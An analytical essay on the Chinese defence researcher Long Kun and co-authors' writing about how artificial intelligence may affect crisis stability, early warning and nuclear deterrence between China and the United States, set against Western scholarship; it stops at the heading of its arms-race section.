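# Long Kun on artificial intelligence and strategic stability among major powers

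## What strategic stability means and what Long Kun has written about it

Long Kun (龙坤) is a Chinese defence researcher who trained at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the Chinese military's university for science and engineering. Since 2019, Long has written with various co-authors about how artificial intelligence might affect relations between nuclear powers. Much of that work focuses on strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for a decisive military advantage.

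American strategists worked out the idea of strategic stability early in the Cold War. Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1959 that nuclear weapons do little to deter an enemy who can destroy them on the ground. A year later Thomas Schelling described how two sides that both prefer peace can still go to war because each expects the other to attack. Chinese writers on the subject cite the same works.

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each have a hundred nuclear missiles. All of A's are in silos whose positions B knows, and B's missiles are accurate enough to destroy them. In a crisis, B's generals can tell their leader that a surprise attack would disarm A, while A's generals can warn their own leader to launch the missiles before they are destroyed. War could start even if neither leader wanted it. If A moves twenty of its missiles onto submarines that B cannot find, B could still destroy the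 other eighty, but the twenty would reach B's cities. A then has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. If B has one too, neither leader has to launch first to avoid being disarmed.

Crisis stability, one part of strategic stability, concerns incentives and pressures to attack or escalate during a confrontation. The exposed silos destroy it and the submarines largely restore it, though a false alarm or a ten-minute deadline could still push a leader into a bad decision. Arms-race stability concerns incentives to build up forces in peacetime. If B starts developing drones that hunt submarines, A may order more submarines years before any crisis. A will act on its beliefs about the drones, which may overstate what they can do. The two kinds of stability can also conflict, since A's extra submarines make the next crisis safer but give B's planners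 a reason to ask for more money.

### How Chinese writers use the term

Long and Zhu Qichao (朱启超), a senior researcher at NUDT, explain the concept in a review of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. Their review, *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How Autonomous Weapons Will Transform Future War") (Zhu and Long, 2019), describes strategic stability as a state that preserves an existing peace, and instability as a dangerous state in which war may break out. It divides strategic stability into "first-strike stability" and "crisis stability". First-strike stability holds when each side fears a retaliation it could not bear and cannot destroy the other's means of retaliating, which is the situation the submarines create. Under crisis stability, Zhu and Long discuss haste, loss of control and the psychology of leaders.

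Zhu and Long's division differs from the one above. Both of its parts concern the temptation to attack, so both fall under crisis stability in the wider sense, and neither covers arms-race stability. Zhu and Long do relay Scharre's warning of an arms race, in which states will hurry to build autonomous weapons for fear that a rival will have them first, but they do so in their history of the weapons, not in their discussion of stability. Their judgement on "strategic stability" therefore does not cover the peacetime build-up.

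Zhu and Long apply the definition to drone swarms. Some scholars hold that swarms favour the attacker and make force easier to use, and so weaken first-strike stability. Zhu and Long report Scharre's reply that the defender may also have swarms, in which case the balance between attack and defence need not shift. That reply works for two evenly matched powers, but not where one side is well ahead, which is what worries many Chinese authors. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, a survey of Chinese-language writing, Su and Yuan (2023) describe a fear that a state with better AI could cast doubt on a less advanced rival's second-strike capability.

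Not everyone in China shares this view. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance", 2020), Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian academics in Beijing, use "strategic stability" in its nuclear sense. They describe current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They conclude that it makes conventional forces more effective and strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence, but leaves stability based on nuclear deterrence unchanged. They even expect AI to help preserve a fragile balance. Their conclusion depends on conventional and nuclear forces remaining separate. One of the Chinese texts that Su and Yuan translate directly disputes this, arguing that better AI would greatly improve a state's ability to disarm a nuclear opponent with conventional weapons.

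Other writers stretch the concept further. Another text in the same survey lists cheaper wars, arms races and new tools for non-state groups among the dangers of autonomous weapons, alongside a shock to "traditional" strategic stability. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, notes that Washington in 2017 considered limiting Chinese investment in American AI, which Wohlstetter probably would not have treated as a matter of strategic stability. The essay appears in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which Saalman (2019) edited for a Stockholm peace institute. By July 2026 the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University was asking, in *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), how to re-examine a concept long tied to nuclear deterrence.

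In its widest and most official use, strategic stability describes the whole relationship between two governments. In May 2026 the presidents of China and the United States met in Beijing, where, as CISS records in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Beijing called the relationship it wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Jia Min, a researcher in Shanghai whose analysis appeared in the newsletter *Pekingnology*, observed that Washington had echoed the phrase, and that Beijing's explanation of it allowed more openly for competition than its earlier slogans had. A Chinese author who warns that AI threatens strategic stability may therefore mean that missile submarines are becoming easier to find, or something much looser about trust and rivalry. Long's texts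 from 2019 to 2022 predate the slogan, and the review with Zhu gives strategic stability a military definition.

### Long Kun, Zhu Qichao and their texts

According to the note on authors in Zhu and Long, in 2019 Zhu directed NUDT's institute for national security and military strategy and was a researcher at its think tank on defence-technology strategy. Long was a master's student in the university's college of arts and sciences and a trainee researcher at the same think tank. By 2020 Long was a doctoral student and still a trainee there. Readers cannot tell which author supplied which argument in their joint article, so its claims should be attributed to both.

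Zhu and Long began their collaboration by translating Scharre's *Army of None* into Chinese with Wang Shu. The translation came out in 2019. Scharre had served in Afghanistan as an American special-operations soldier and later led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, so the book gave Chinese readers the thinking of someone who had helped write American policy. The review followed in the second 2019 issue of the Chinese edition of *China International Strategy Review*. About two of its fifteen pages deal with strategic stability, and the rest cover ethics, the laws of war, arms control and the history of the weapons.

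Most of those two pages summarise Scharre, so not every argument in them is Long's. Zhu and Long give their own cautious judgement at the end. They call Scharre's discussion open-ended, note that many effects of AI are only beginning to appear, and conclude that nobody can yet settle whether autonomous weapons will strengthen or damage strategic stability. Citing the review as a Chinese military warning that AI is destabilising would overstate their conclusion.

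The same pair wrote an English-language article, "How will artificial intelligence impact Sino–US relations?", also published in 2019 in *China International Strategy Review*. Its title is about the relationship between two powers rather than a class of weapons.

Long's most regular co-author in these years was Xu Nengwu (徐能武). They wrote mainly about lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, although states dispute the definition. In 2019 they published an article on the United Nations debate over these weapons, which takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A second article, published in the Shanghai journal *Global Review* in 2020, discussed the difficulties of controlling these weapons, possible solutions, and a strategy for taking part in the negotiations. In 2022 they wrote about the risks of military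 AI more generally.

In 2020, Long and Wen Lihao wrote about AI, cyber operations and nuclear safety. Of the texts discussed here, this one deals most directly with nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures and communications through which leaders receive warnings and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In 2021, Long and a co-author cited as Li W. published an article on the opportunities and challenges that AI brings to military security. They agreed with the common view that AI could bring about a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons.

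All of this appeared while the Chinese military was making AI a formal goal, which gave a student at a military university good reason to choose the subject. The military calls the building of AI into its forces and operations "intelligentisation". Su and Yuan trace the adjective "intelligentised" to the 2015 defence white paper, where the official English translation used only "smart", and find "intelligentised warfare" in the 2019 edition.

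### What the articles can show about Chinese policy

NUDT belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so readers abroad can easily take an article by its staff or students as a statement of the PLA's intentions. Long's publications give little reason to read them that way. They are journal articles and a book review, and Long was a student when the earliest of them appeared. Zhu held a more senior post, but running a research institute does not amount to setting nuclear doctrine.

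Official documents are better sources for policy than expert writing. Su and Yuan cover the two in separate chapters and found that they differed. The Chinese government's 2021 position paper on military AI required that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" but did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Chinese experts, including some PLA officers, had gone further, broadly agreeing that at the strategic level AI should only assist and humans should keep the final decision. Anyone who treated the experts' views as government policy in 2023 would have credited Beijing with a nuclear commitment that the position paper did not contain. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden did affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, so on this point the experts' views were a fair guide to where policy was heading, though this does not show that the experts influenced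 it.

Borrowing from Western scholars makes it even harder to infer what China is building from what its scholars write. In a passage that Su and Yuan quote, Wen and Long write that AI might improve nuclear command and communications, help missiles and air defences find and track targets, and make delivery systems more autonomous and harder to jam. They were following a Western scholar, Johnson (2019), whose *The Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* is about how AI-enhanced cyber weapons could compromise the nuclear forces of states in general. The list is therefore evidence of what Wen and Long had read and thought worth passing on, but almost no evidence of what China was building. Su and Yuan give the wider literature somewhat more weight because its topics match priorities in the 2015 white paper, such as early warning (the sensors and analysis that detect an incoming attack) and rapid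 response. The topics do match, but any nuclear power modernising its forces would list similar ones.

In the review, Zhu and Long discuss a dozen or so weapons and research projects, including the American Aegis air-defence system, an Israeli drone, a South Korean sentry robot and a Russian combat robot, but they name no Chinese ones. Their sharpest criticisms of Scharre are political objections to the phrase "rogue states", to the Japanese name for islands that China claims, and to remarks about Chinese surveillance and Russian disinformation. The pattern continues in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025), which starts from the premise that the United States is "aggressively" building AI into its arsenal to stay ahead. Such arguments may be right about the United States, but they are a poor source on China's own forces, and an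 author's failure to mention a Chinese system is not evidence that it does not exist.

In 2025, the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, reported a continuing debate among Chinese specialists over how far AI-enabled conventional weapons threaten China's nuclear forces and how safely AI could process early-warning data. Long's articles contribute to that debate. They are good evidence of which dangers researchers inside the military's education system could discuss in print, and of how closely those researchers followed American work. The Chinese translation of *Army of None*, for example, appeared about a year after the original.

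## Crisis stability: decision speed, machine error and escalation

A confrontation between nuclear powers would probably begin with ships, aircraft and drones, well before anyone considered using a nuclear weapon. Chinese writers give four reasons why AI in these conventional forces could make a confrontation harder to control. Commanders may have to decide faster. Machines may make errors that nobody can predict or explain. An opponent may read intent into something a machine did by itself. And governments may use force more readily when they risk hardware instead of soldiers.

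The texts support attributing only part of this argument to Long. Zhu and Long's remarks on crisis stability in the 2019 review concern speed and error and touch on misreading, but they present the idea that force would become easier to use only as other scholars' opinion. The three passages that Su and Yuan translate from Long and Xu's 2022 article all propose remedies, and the dangers they mention are that humans could lose control of nuclear weapons and that AI-enabled small arms could reach terrorists. The "third revolution" that Li and Long foresaw in 2021 is compatible with either calmer or more violent crises. Su and Yuan's quotations on unexplained error, excessive speed and cheaper war come from other Chinese authors.

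### Decision speed

AI speeds up military decisions mainly by taking over staff work. In a 2022 study of American army command systems, which Su and Yuan quote, Wang Yuanhang describes Deep Green, an American project inspired by how the chess computer Deep Blue anticipated an opponent's next move. The software was to produce several plans, from which the commander would pick one without worrying about the details. It was meant to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers often call the Boyd cycle. Jia and Wang expect AI to speed up the same cycle and count this as an advantage in combat. It may well be one, but in a crisis both sides may still want to stop, and they would need time to do so.

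Suppose two navies face each other in a strait, and each needs ten minutes to answer the other's last move. The staff spend eight minutes working out what happened, and the commander spends two deciding what to do. Together, the two navies can make two moves in twenty minutes. If software does both jobs in ten seconds, they can make 120 moves in that time, and the leaders in the two capitals may not have met yet.

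The figure of 120 is an upper limit. Ships and aircraft still need minutes to move into position, so the quickest exchanges would involve jamming, cyber operations and defensive fire. The software can also make 120 moves only if both governments have allowed it to act without human approval. If a navy lets its software shoot down incoming missiles but not fire on ships, a person has to decide before the exchange can escalate to firing on a ship. The "automatic escalation" that Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun described in 2021 therefore depends on the permissions governments give in advance as well as on the machines' speed.

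Speed can do harm even when people make every decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the American political scientist Horowitz (2026) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation, and argues that time pressure pushes leaders towards quick judgement. Horowitz adds that a state that expects to lose a conventional war very fast may fear that its leaders will have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, and may prepare to use them sooner.

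Horowitz replies that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, including under severe time pressure, so a faster defeat need not upset deterrence. This argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack meant to win the conventional battle could also damage nuclear command.

### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Faster analysis might also slow a crisis down. Horowitz argues that if software recognises a missile launch sooner, the decision-maker has more time to consider a response and is under less pressure to act on a false warning. The same reasoning applies to conventional forces. Suppose that in the strait the commander keeps the decision and the software does only the analysis. If the other side still allows ten minutes for an answer, the commander has nine minutes and fifty seconds to think instead of two minutes.

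But the other side has AI as well. If its forces now move so quickly that the commander must respond within two minutes, the commander has one minute and fifty seconds left to decide, slightly less than before, even though the analysis runs 48 times faster. The commander gains time only if AI shortens the analysis by more than the opponent's AI shortens the deadline. In this example, the break-even point is a deadline of two minutes and ten seconds.

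Militaries buy AI partly to give the opponent less time to decide. Horowitz quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on operating at "machine speed", which means acting before the opponent has finished deciding. Once shooting starts, each side will therefore try to take away the time the other has saved. The objection is much stronger before shooting starts. A government does not have to respond to the boarding of a patrol boat within two minutes, so if it learns within seconds what happened, it can spend the rest of the day deciding what to do. It benefits only if someone uses that time to question the software's analysis instead of accepting the first answer.

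In a 2022 article that Su and Yuan translate in part, Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting expect an AI command system to give leaders a fuller picture of the battlefield, simulate both sides' forces and attach probabilities to possible outcomes. They also warn that using AI for surveillance and reconnaissance during a crisis may compress decision time and raise tension. These claims are consistent if the first describes what one side gains from having the system and the second describes what happens when both sides know it is running. In July 2026 CISS was still asking whether shorter decision cycles and more visible military operations would strengthen stability or make miscalculation more likely.

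### Errors that nobody can explain

Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin, whose 2020 article on AI and nuclear weapons Su and Yuan quote, give the clearest account of machine error among these Chinese texts. They argue that AI's behaviour is hard to predict, which makes accidents more likely. They also argue that because AI cannot give reasons for its instructions, people are unlikely to believe them. Xu Jing, Wu Hao and Tang Chuan added in 2021 that a system may fail to distinguish a real threat from a fault in its own workings, or a combatant from a civilian, and that high speed makes such mistakes more dangerous.

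The two parts of Wu, Shi and Xia's argument are in tension. An unpredictable error starts a fight only if somebody acts on it. If officers distrust a system that cannot explain itself, its errors do less harm, but they will also ignore it when it is right. The danger of machine error in a crisis therefore depends heavily on how much people trust the machine.

In Horowitz's theory, trust in a new technology passes through three stages. In the automation bias period, named after a habit psychologists have identified, people often expect too much of the technology and stop looking for its mistakes. In the trust gap period, after some disappointments, they trust it less than they should, even while it improves. In the calibrated period, they have enough experience to know what it can do. Horowitz thinks the first period is the most dangerous for strategic stability. A system that is destabilising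 when introduced could therefore become helpful a decade later.

There is decent evidence for each kind of mistake. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick that Horowitz cites, some participants did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid, and others did it without one. Those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A laboratory monitoring task is very different from a naval standoff, but Horowitz also gives a wartime example from 2003, when misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's identification of friend and foe led to friendly fire. For the opposite mistake, he cites the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that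 already worked, probably harming their army.

None of these cases involves modern AI in a crisis between great powers. Horowitz accepts that there is not yet evidence for an empirical judgement, and notes that the stages are notional. Accidents can turn an organisation against a technology altogether, and slightly too much distrust may be useful if it keeps an officer checking the screen. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also found overconfidence concentrated among people with little knowledge and experience of AI, which suggests that training could shorten the dangerous period.

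The theory has two weaknesses when applied to a crisis. First, operators build up experience only if a system stays much the same, and AI systems keep changing. A crew that has learned the faults of one version may receive another with different faults before the next confrontation. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers, on average, put machines capable of mathematical research about 45 years away, but they arrived in under ten. Horowitz thinks that fast progress may reduce accidents, which is plausible, but it also leaves operators less time to learn the systems. Second, a navy that has learned when to doubt its own software may still not know how far its opponent trusts a different system.

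Chinese military writing gives a rough idea of opinion there. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, most of them written by people at military institutes, universities and companies. The great majority urged China to adopt AI quickly. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were among the few to object, warning that a hasty introduction could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The general enthusiasm looks like that of Horowitz's first stage, although the sample probably exaggerates it, since people who write such articles tend to believe in the subject. The articles also do not show what officers would do when operating such systems. Horowitz expects militaries to be more careful than the articles suggest, because they want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving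 up control over escalation.

Error remains a problem even when a human is in charge. The Global Challenges Foundation's *How is AI integrated in military decision-making?* (2025) is about systems that only analyse intelligence and make recommendations to commanders. It warns that even these could cause accidental escalation if they fail, meet circumstances they cannot handle, or are hacked.

### Misread intentions

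In the passages that Su and Yuan translate, Cai and Dai describe three ways AI could lead to misjudgement. One side may misinterpret the goal of the other's AI. Accidents and malicious interference may cause autonomous weapons and similar systems to produce false signals. Algorithms and political bots may also spread propaganda that misleads decision-makers.

The first two are hard to separate in practice. If a drone crosses a line it was supposed to stay behind, the government on the other side must guess whether somebody ordered the flight, the software failed or a third party took control. A piloted aircraft raises similar questions, but a pilot can answer the radio and tell investigators afterwards what happened. The drone's owner may be unable to explain what it did. The complaint by Wu, Shi and Xia therefore also applies to dealings with an opponent. If commanders cannot explain why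 their own system acted as it did, their government has no convincing account to give, and the opponent will struggle to tell an honest report of a malfunction from a lie about a deliberate probe.

This can also encourage restraint. If both governments know that machines malfunction, each has a reason to wait before treating a strange manoeuvre as an attack, and a side that ordered a probe can back down by calling it a fault. How often that happens will depend on how the two governments already regard each other, because neither will accept malfunction as an excuse if each assumes the worst of the other.

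The propaganda route does not depend on military AI, so it would remain open even if both armed forces gave up autonomous weapons or kept them under human control. Zhu and Long's remarks on crisis stability do not include this route, so Cai and Dai are describing a wider problem. Cai and Dai also think that in the short term AI matters more for conventional deterrence and stability than for nuclear deterrence. If they are right, misjudgement among conventional forces deserves attention even apart from the risk that it might end in nuclear war.

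### A lower threshold for force

Liu Yangyue argued in 2018, in a passage that Su and Yuan translate, that autonomous weapons could change the costs and benefits of war and greatly lower the threshold for starting one. A leader who sends a crewed aircraft into disputed airspace risks public anger if the pilot is killed or captured, whereas sending a drone risks only money. Jia and Wang partly support this argument, since they expect AI to make unmanned units cheaper and more capable. But they also think AI strengthens conventional deterrence, which would make war less likely because a side considering an attack would face more effective defences.

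Liu's claim is most persuasive for small uses of force, such as a surveillance flight, a warning shot or the seizure of an unmanned boat. It is much less persuasive for a full-scale war between China and the United States, where missiles would kill people on ships and at bases even if none of the attacking machines carried a crew.

Even for small incidents, a lower threshold does not necessarily make crises more dangerous. Because a drone has no crew, a government is more willing to send it, but also more willing to accept its loss, since no one has died. The overall risk depends on the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. If drones double the number of incidents and halve the chance that each escalates, the risk is unchanged. It rises if governments come to treat expensive drones as they treat crewed aircraft, or if drones are sent so close to ships and bases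 that a mistake kills someone.

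## Nuclear deterrence: early warning, command and retaliation

A nuclear power can build AI into its own warning and command systems, or use it to find an opponent's weapons. In June 2020, Wen Lihao (文力浩) and Long published 人工智能与网络的结合将如何影响核安全 ("How the Combination of AI and Cyber Will Affect Nuclear Safety") on the website Military Tech Online. In the title, 安全 covers both safety from accidents and security against attack.

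### The uses that Wen and Long list

The first of the three uses Wen and Long list is better nuclear command and communications. The Chinese original also mentions intelligence, which would include judging whether an attack has begun, but Su and Yuan's English translation omits it. Han Hongtao was more specific in 2022, suggesting that machine learning could compare data from many sources to recognise an attack sooner, and that AI could help damaged networks repair themselves.

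The second use, better target tracking, would help a country stop incoming warheads. It could also help that country destroy an opponent's launchers and intercept any missiles fired in retaliation.

The last item is more accurate, autonomous and jam-resistant delivery, which might let a missile hold its course when an enemy feeds it false navigation signals. "Autonomous" here refers to how the delivery system operates, not to who decides to launch. Wu, Shi and Xia went further that year, discussing launchers that could carry out strikes autonomously. They thought engineers could build such launchers, and that the main obstacles were reliability, legal and moral objections, and the military's distrust.

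Since Wen and Long were following Johnson's 2019 article, Johnson deserves the credit for the list. They may also have used *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (January 2020), in which Johnson and Eleanor Krabill asked how the links between AI and cyberspace might affect the security of nuclear systems, a question that Wen and Long's title almost repeats.

Wen and Long appear to add little. In the translated passage, they name no Chinese programme, give no test results and do not say which uses would be dangerous. The theme was not new in China either. Luo Xi had written in 2019 of a "new trinity" of AI, cyber and nuclear weapons, in which autonomous software could protect a country's own command system or search an opponent's for weaknesses.

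### False and manipulated warnings

The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) opens with Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow in September 1983 when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. Petrov judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

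Petrov was right to consider how likely an attack was before trusting the satellites, as some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a warning system gives one verdict a day, and the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99.9% of real attacks. On a day without an attack it raises a false alarm 1 time in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over ten million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would catch nearly all of them, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real only about 9% of the time:

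P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.999) / (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

Detecting every attack would leave this figure at about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise it to about 50%. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Marion Messmer argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. On these numbers, the benefit would have to come mainly from software that is better at filtering out sunlight, since detection is already close to perfect.

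A second sensor can help far more. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, an alarm from both is real about 99.9% of the time. In November 1979, a training scenario showing a large Soviet attack appeared on live screens at the American air-defence headquarters. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. AI could weaken this protection if one model interprets the data from both sensors, or if engineers train two models on the same simulated attacks. Both alarms could then be false for the same reason, and in the worst case the second would add no information.

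Engineers would also struggle to tell how well such a system worked. No country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so they would have to train and test the software largely on simulations. According to one of the Chinese texts in Su and Yuan's survey, command systems in general have a similar problem, with little data and few examples labelled with the correct judgement. Confirming a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 days would take decades of service, during which the software would change many times.

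The calculation also assumes that errors happen by chance. According to another Chinese text in the survey, an opponent or third party could contaminate the training data so that the system misclassifies what it detects, and users often cannot verify the system's warnings in the real world. Johnson and Krabill describe nuclear command systems as increasingly vulnerable to cyber attack. A nuclear opponent would usually have little reason to fake its own attack, since doing so might provoke a real one in return. It would have more reason to suppress a true alarm, or to cause so many false ones that officers stop believing the system. A third party that wanted the two countries to fight might fake an attack.

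In a crisis, leaders would have good reason to take an alarm more seriously. If the chance of an attack that day rises to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the same system is real about 91% of the time. But they have to estimate that chance themselves, and if they overestimate it, they will trust the alarm too much.

### Better surveillance and the survival of launchers

AI could also weaken deterrence by giving an attacker correct information. If a country had 100 mobile launchers and a rival's surprise attack would destroy each with probability 0.6, an average of 40 would survive. If AI helped the rival find and follow the launchers, raising the probability to 0.95, the average would fall to 5. These figures are also invented, and they assume that the rival has enough weapons to attack every launcher, that no launcher fires before the attack arrives, and that the fate of one launcher does not affect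 another's. The surviving launchers would still need to receive orders and get their missiles past any defences.

If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', the stronger attack has less than a 1% chance of destroying all 100. But suppose the rival's plan depends on breaking into one communications network that reveals every launcher's position. The attack might then have a 95% chance of destroying them all and a 5% chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still five, but the owner is far more likely to be disarmed. The 5% chance that all 100 launchers can fire back might still be enough to deter the rival.

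Jia and Wang doubt that AI could do this to a great power. They point out that software can only process the signals that sensors receive, and the other side can hide its forces and plant false signals. If sensors detect only 70 of the 100 launchers in the example, 30 would survive even if the software and missiles worked perfectly.

They then argue that drones with conventional explosives could not break open a hardened silo, and that even nuclear-armed drones would be less effective than ballistic missiles because of their limited range. Drones would also struggle to find every launcher hidden in mountain caves deep inside a large country, and a limited number of underwater drones could not find and sink every missile submarine in the open ocean.

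Jia and Wang also expect the surviving missiles to get through missile defences. Drones would have to be close to the launch site to intercept a missile while its engines were burning, and the missile would later be too fast for them. AI might help existing defences recognise warheads, but those defences would still depend on the same costly interceptors. Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at great speed, would be even harder to stop.

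The argument about sensors is still strong, although Jia and Wang's picture of AI as a tool for narrow tasks with clear rules is badly out of date. The argument about drones is weaker, because an attacker who used AI to find a launcher could destroy it with an ordinary missile, and accurate nuclear missiles can already threaten silos without AI. Jia and Wang argue earlier in the article that AI makes unmanned units cheaper and lets large numbers of them serve as sensors, which would let an attacker see more. Distance would still protect launchers deep inland, though probably less well than when surveillance depended on a few expensive aircraft and satellites.

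They also set the attacker the very demanding test of finding every launcher. It might not need to do so if it believed its missile defences could deal with the missiles from five surviving launchers. Jia and Wang cite a 2019 estimate that China had 290 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, and treat this restraint as evidence of how China views the survival of its weapons. By 2023 Su and Yuan were calling the Chinese arsenal "rapidly growing", which makes that inference harder to support.

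Jia and Wang accept that conventional operations could cause nuclear escalation by accident. They cite Zhao Tong and Li Bin's example of American underwater drones that follow Chinese attack submarines. The same drones could threaten China's missile submarines, so Beijing might believe its nuclear deterrent was in danger even if Washington did not intend to threaten it. Beijing might then respond with force, and Washington might see the response as a provocation.

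### Doubt about retaliation

Jia and Wang focus on how many weapons would survive, but leaders have to act on how many they think would. One of the Chinese texts that Su and Yuan translate argues that AI can undermine deterrence without destroying its basis, by making retaliation less credible. Its author expects this to put leaders under more pressure to strike first, or to lead their countries to build more dangerous weapons.

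John Shanahan, a retired American air force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI, makes a similar argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he warns that a state may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if a rival can reliably locate its mobile launchers or submerged submarines. He thinks the incentive to strike first would grow further if AI also automated decisions or launches.

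Doubt can restrain an attacker too. Suppose neither side knows whether an attack would destroy each of the 100 launchers with probability 0.6 or 0.95. A cautious attacker has to plan for forty surviving launchers, so it may be deterred even while a cautious owner, who plans for only five, is frightened.

Even a country that feared losing its launchers would gain little by striking first if its rival had submarines that could retaliate. It would more plausibly spread the launchers out, build more of them, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Launch on warning protects the missiles from destruction but forces leaders to act on an alarm before they can confirm it. In the earlier example, ten of eleven such alarms were false. Better surveillance by one country could therefore make the other country's false alarms more dangerous,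 even if the surveillance never worked as well as feared.

Jia and Wang say in a footnote that a state with reliable retaliatory forces does not need launch on warning, which would leave its leaders even less time to decide. But the Jamestown Foundation reported in 2025 that China was developing its early-warning systems to support such a posture, which gave Beijing more reason to use AI to process the data. China may want launch on warning only as insurance, so this does not prove that its leaders doubt their forces would survive. Still, the footnote is less reassuring about China than it was in 2020.

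### Which nuclear uses help and which endanger

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Scharre, whose book Long helped translate, and Michael Depp argue that AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient, both of which would strengthen deterrence. They add that AI in nuclear operations could have "world-ending effects" if used improperly, and that designers must allow for the strengths and limits of both people and machines.

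Shanahan accepts that AI might improve early warning and says it could also help verify arms-control agreements and keep warheads safe and reliable. But Shanahan expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortens the time for nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in a launch. Shanahan sees the clearest value in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also sees benefits in operational planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance. If software wrongly predicts that a pump will fail, engineers can inspect it without anyone having to decide within ten minutes whether to start a war.

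Tracking an opponent's forces is harder to classify as stabilising or destabilising. Shanahan lists more consistent tracking among the possible stabilising effects, but continuous monitoring of another state's nuclear forces among the most destabilising. The same satellites and software could both reassure a government that no attack is coming and show it where to aim. An opponent that sees only the satellites cannot know which use the government intends.

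Scharre and Depp's 2024 argument concerns AI in nuclear command and control, but Shanahan is at least as worried about systems outside it. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them or could. Nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive.

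Suppose an image-recognition model mistakenly detects an opponent dispersing its missile launchers. An analyst includes the finding in an ordinary intelligence report, and leaders raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the warning system then raises a false alarm, they will think it 91% likely to be real instead of 9%. A ban on AI in nuclear command would not prevent this, because the AI was used in ordinary intelligence work and not in the warning system.

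Shanahan also thought in September 2025 that large language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since, so the complaint about brittleness is weaker now. It still makes sense to require, as Shanahan proposed, that anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options disclose it. Leaders could then at least ask which parts a person had checked.

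### What was publicly known in 2026

Public evidence of AI in nuclear systems remained limited in 2026. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon had continued work on some nuclear uses, such as the cybersecurity of command systems, but was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Shanahan fears that conventional uses of this kind could indirectly influence nuclear decisions.

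Ding and Jiang claimed in 2025 that the United States was letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones, and that this could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes. That year, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But Shanahan also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Cotton's statement is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's finding, unless "decision-making" meant only preparatory work. The later work on cybersecurity suggests AI had begun to enter the American command network, though in a role far from the decision to launch.

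Less is known about other countries. One Chinese text in Su and Yuan's survey reports that Russia and many other states already use AI at long-range radar stations to identify military aircraft and other targets. Identifying targets is a warning function, but the text does not show that AI decides whether a nuclear attack is under way. Su and Yuan also found that Chinese discussions of AI in nuclear command focused on China's competitors. The Jamestown Foundation's report describes a motive for China to use AI in early warning, but it does not establish that China has deployed such a system.

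## Arms-race stability: rivalry between the United States and China and proposals for limits

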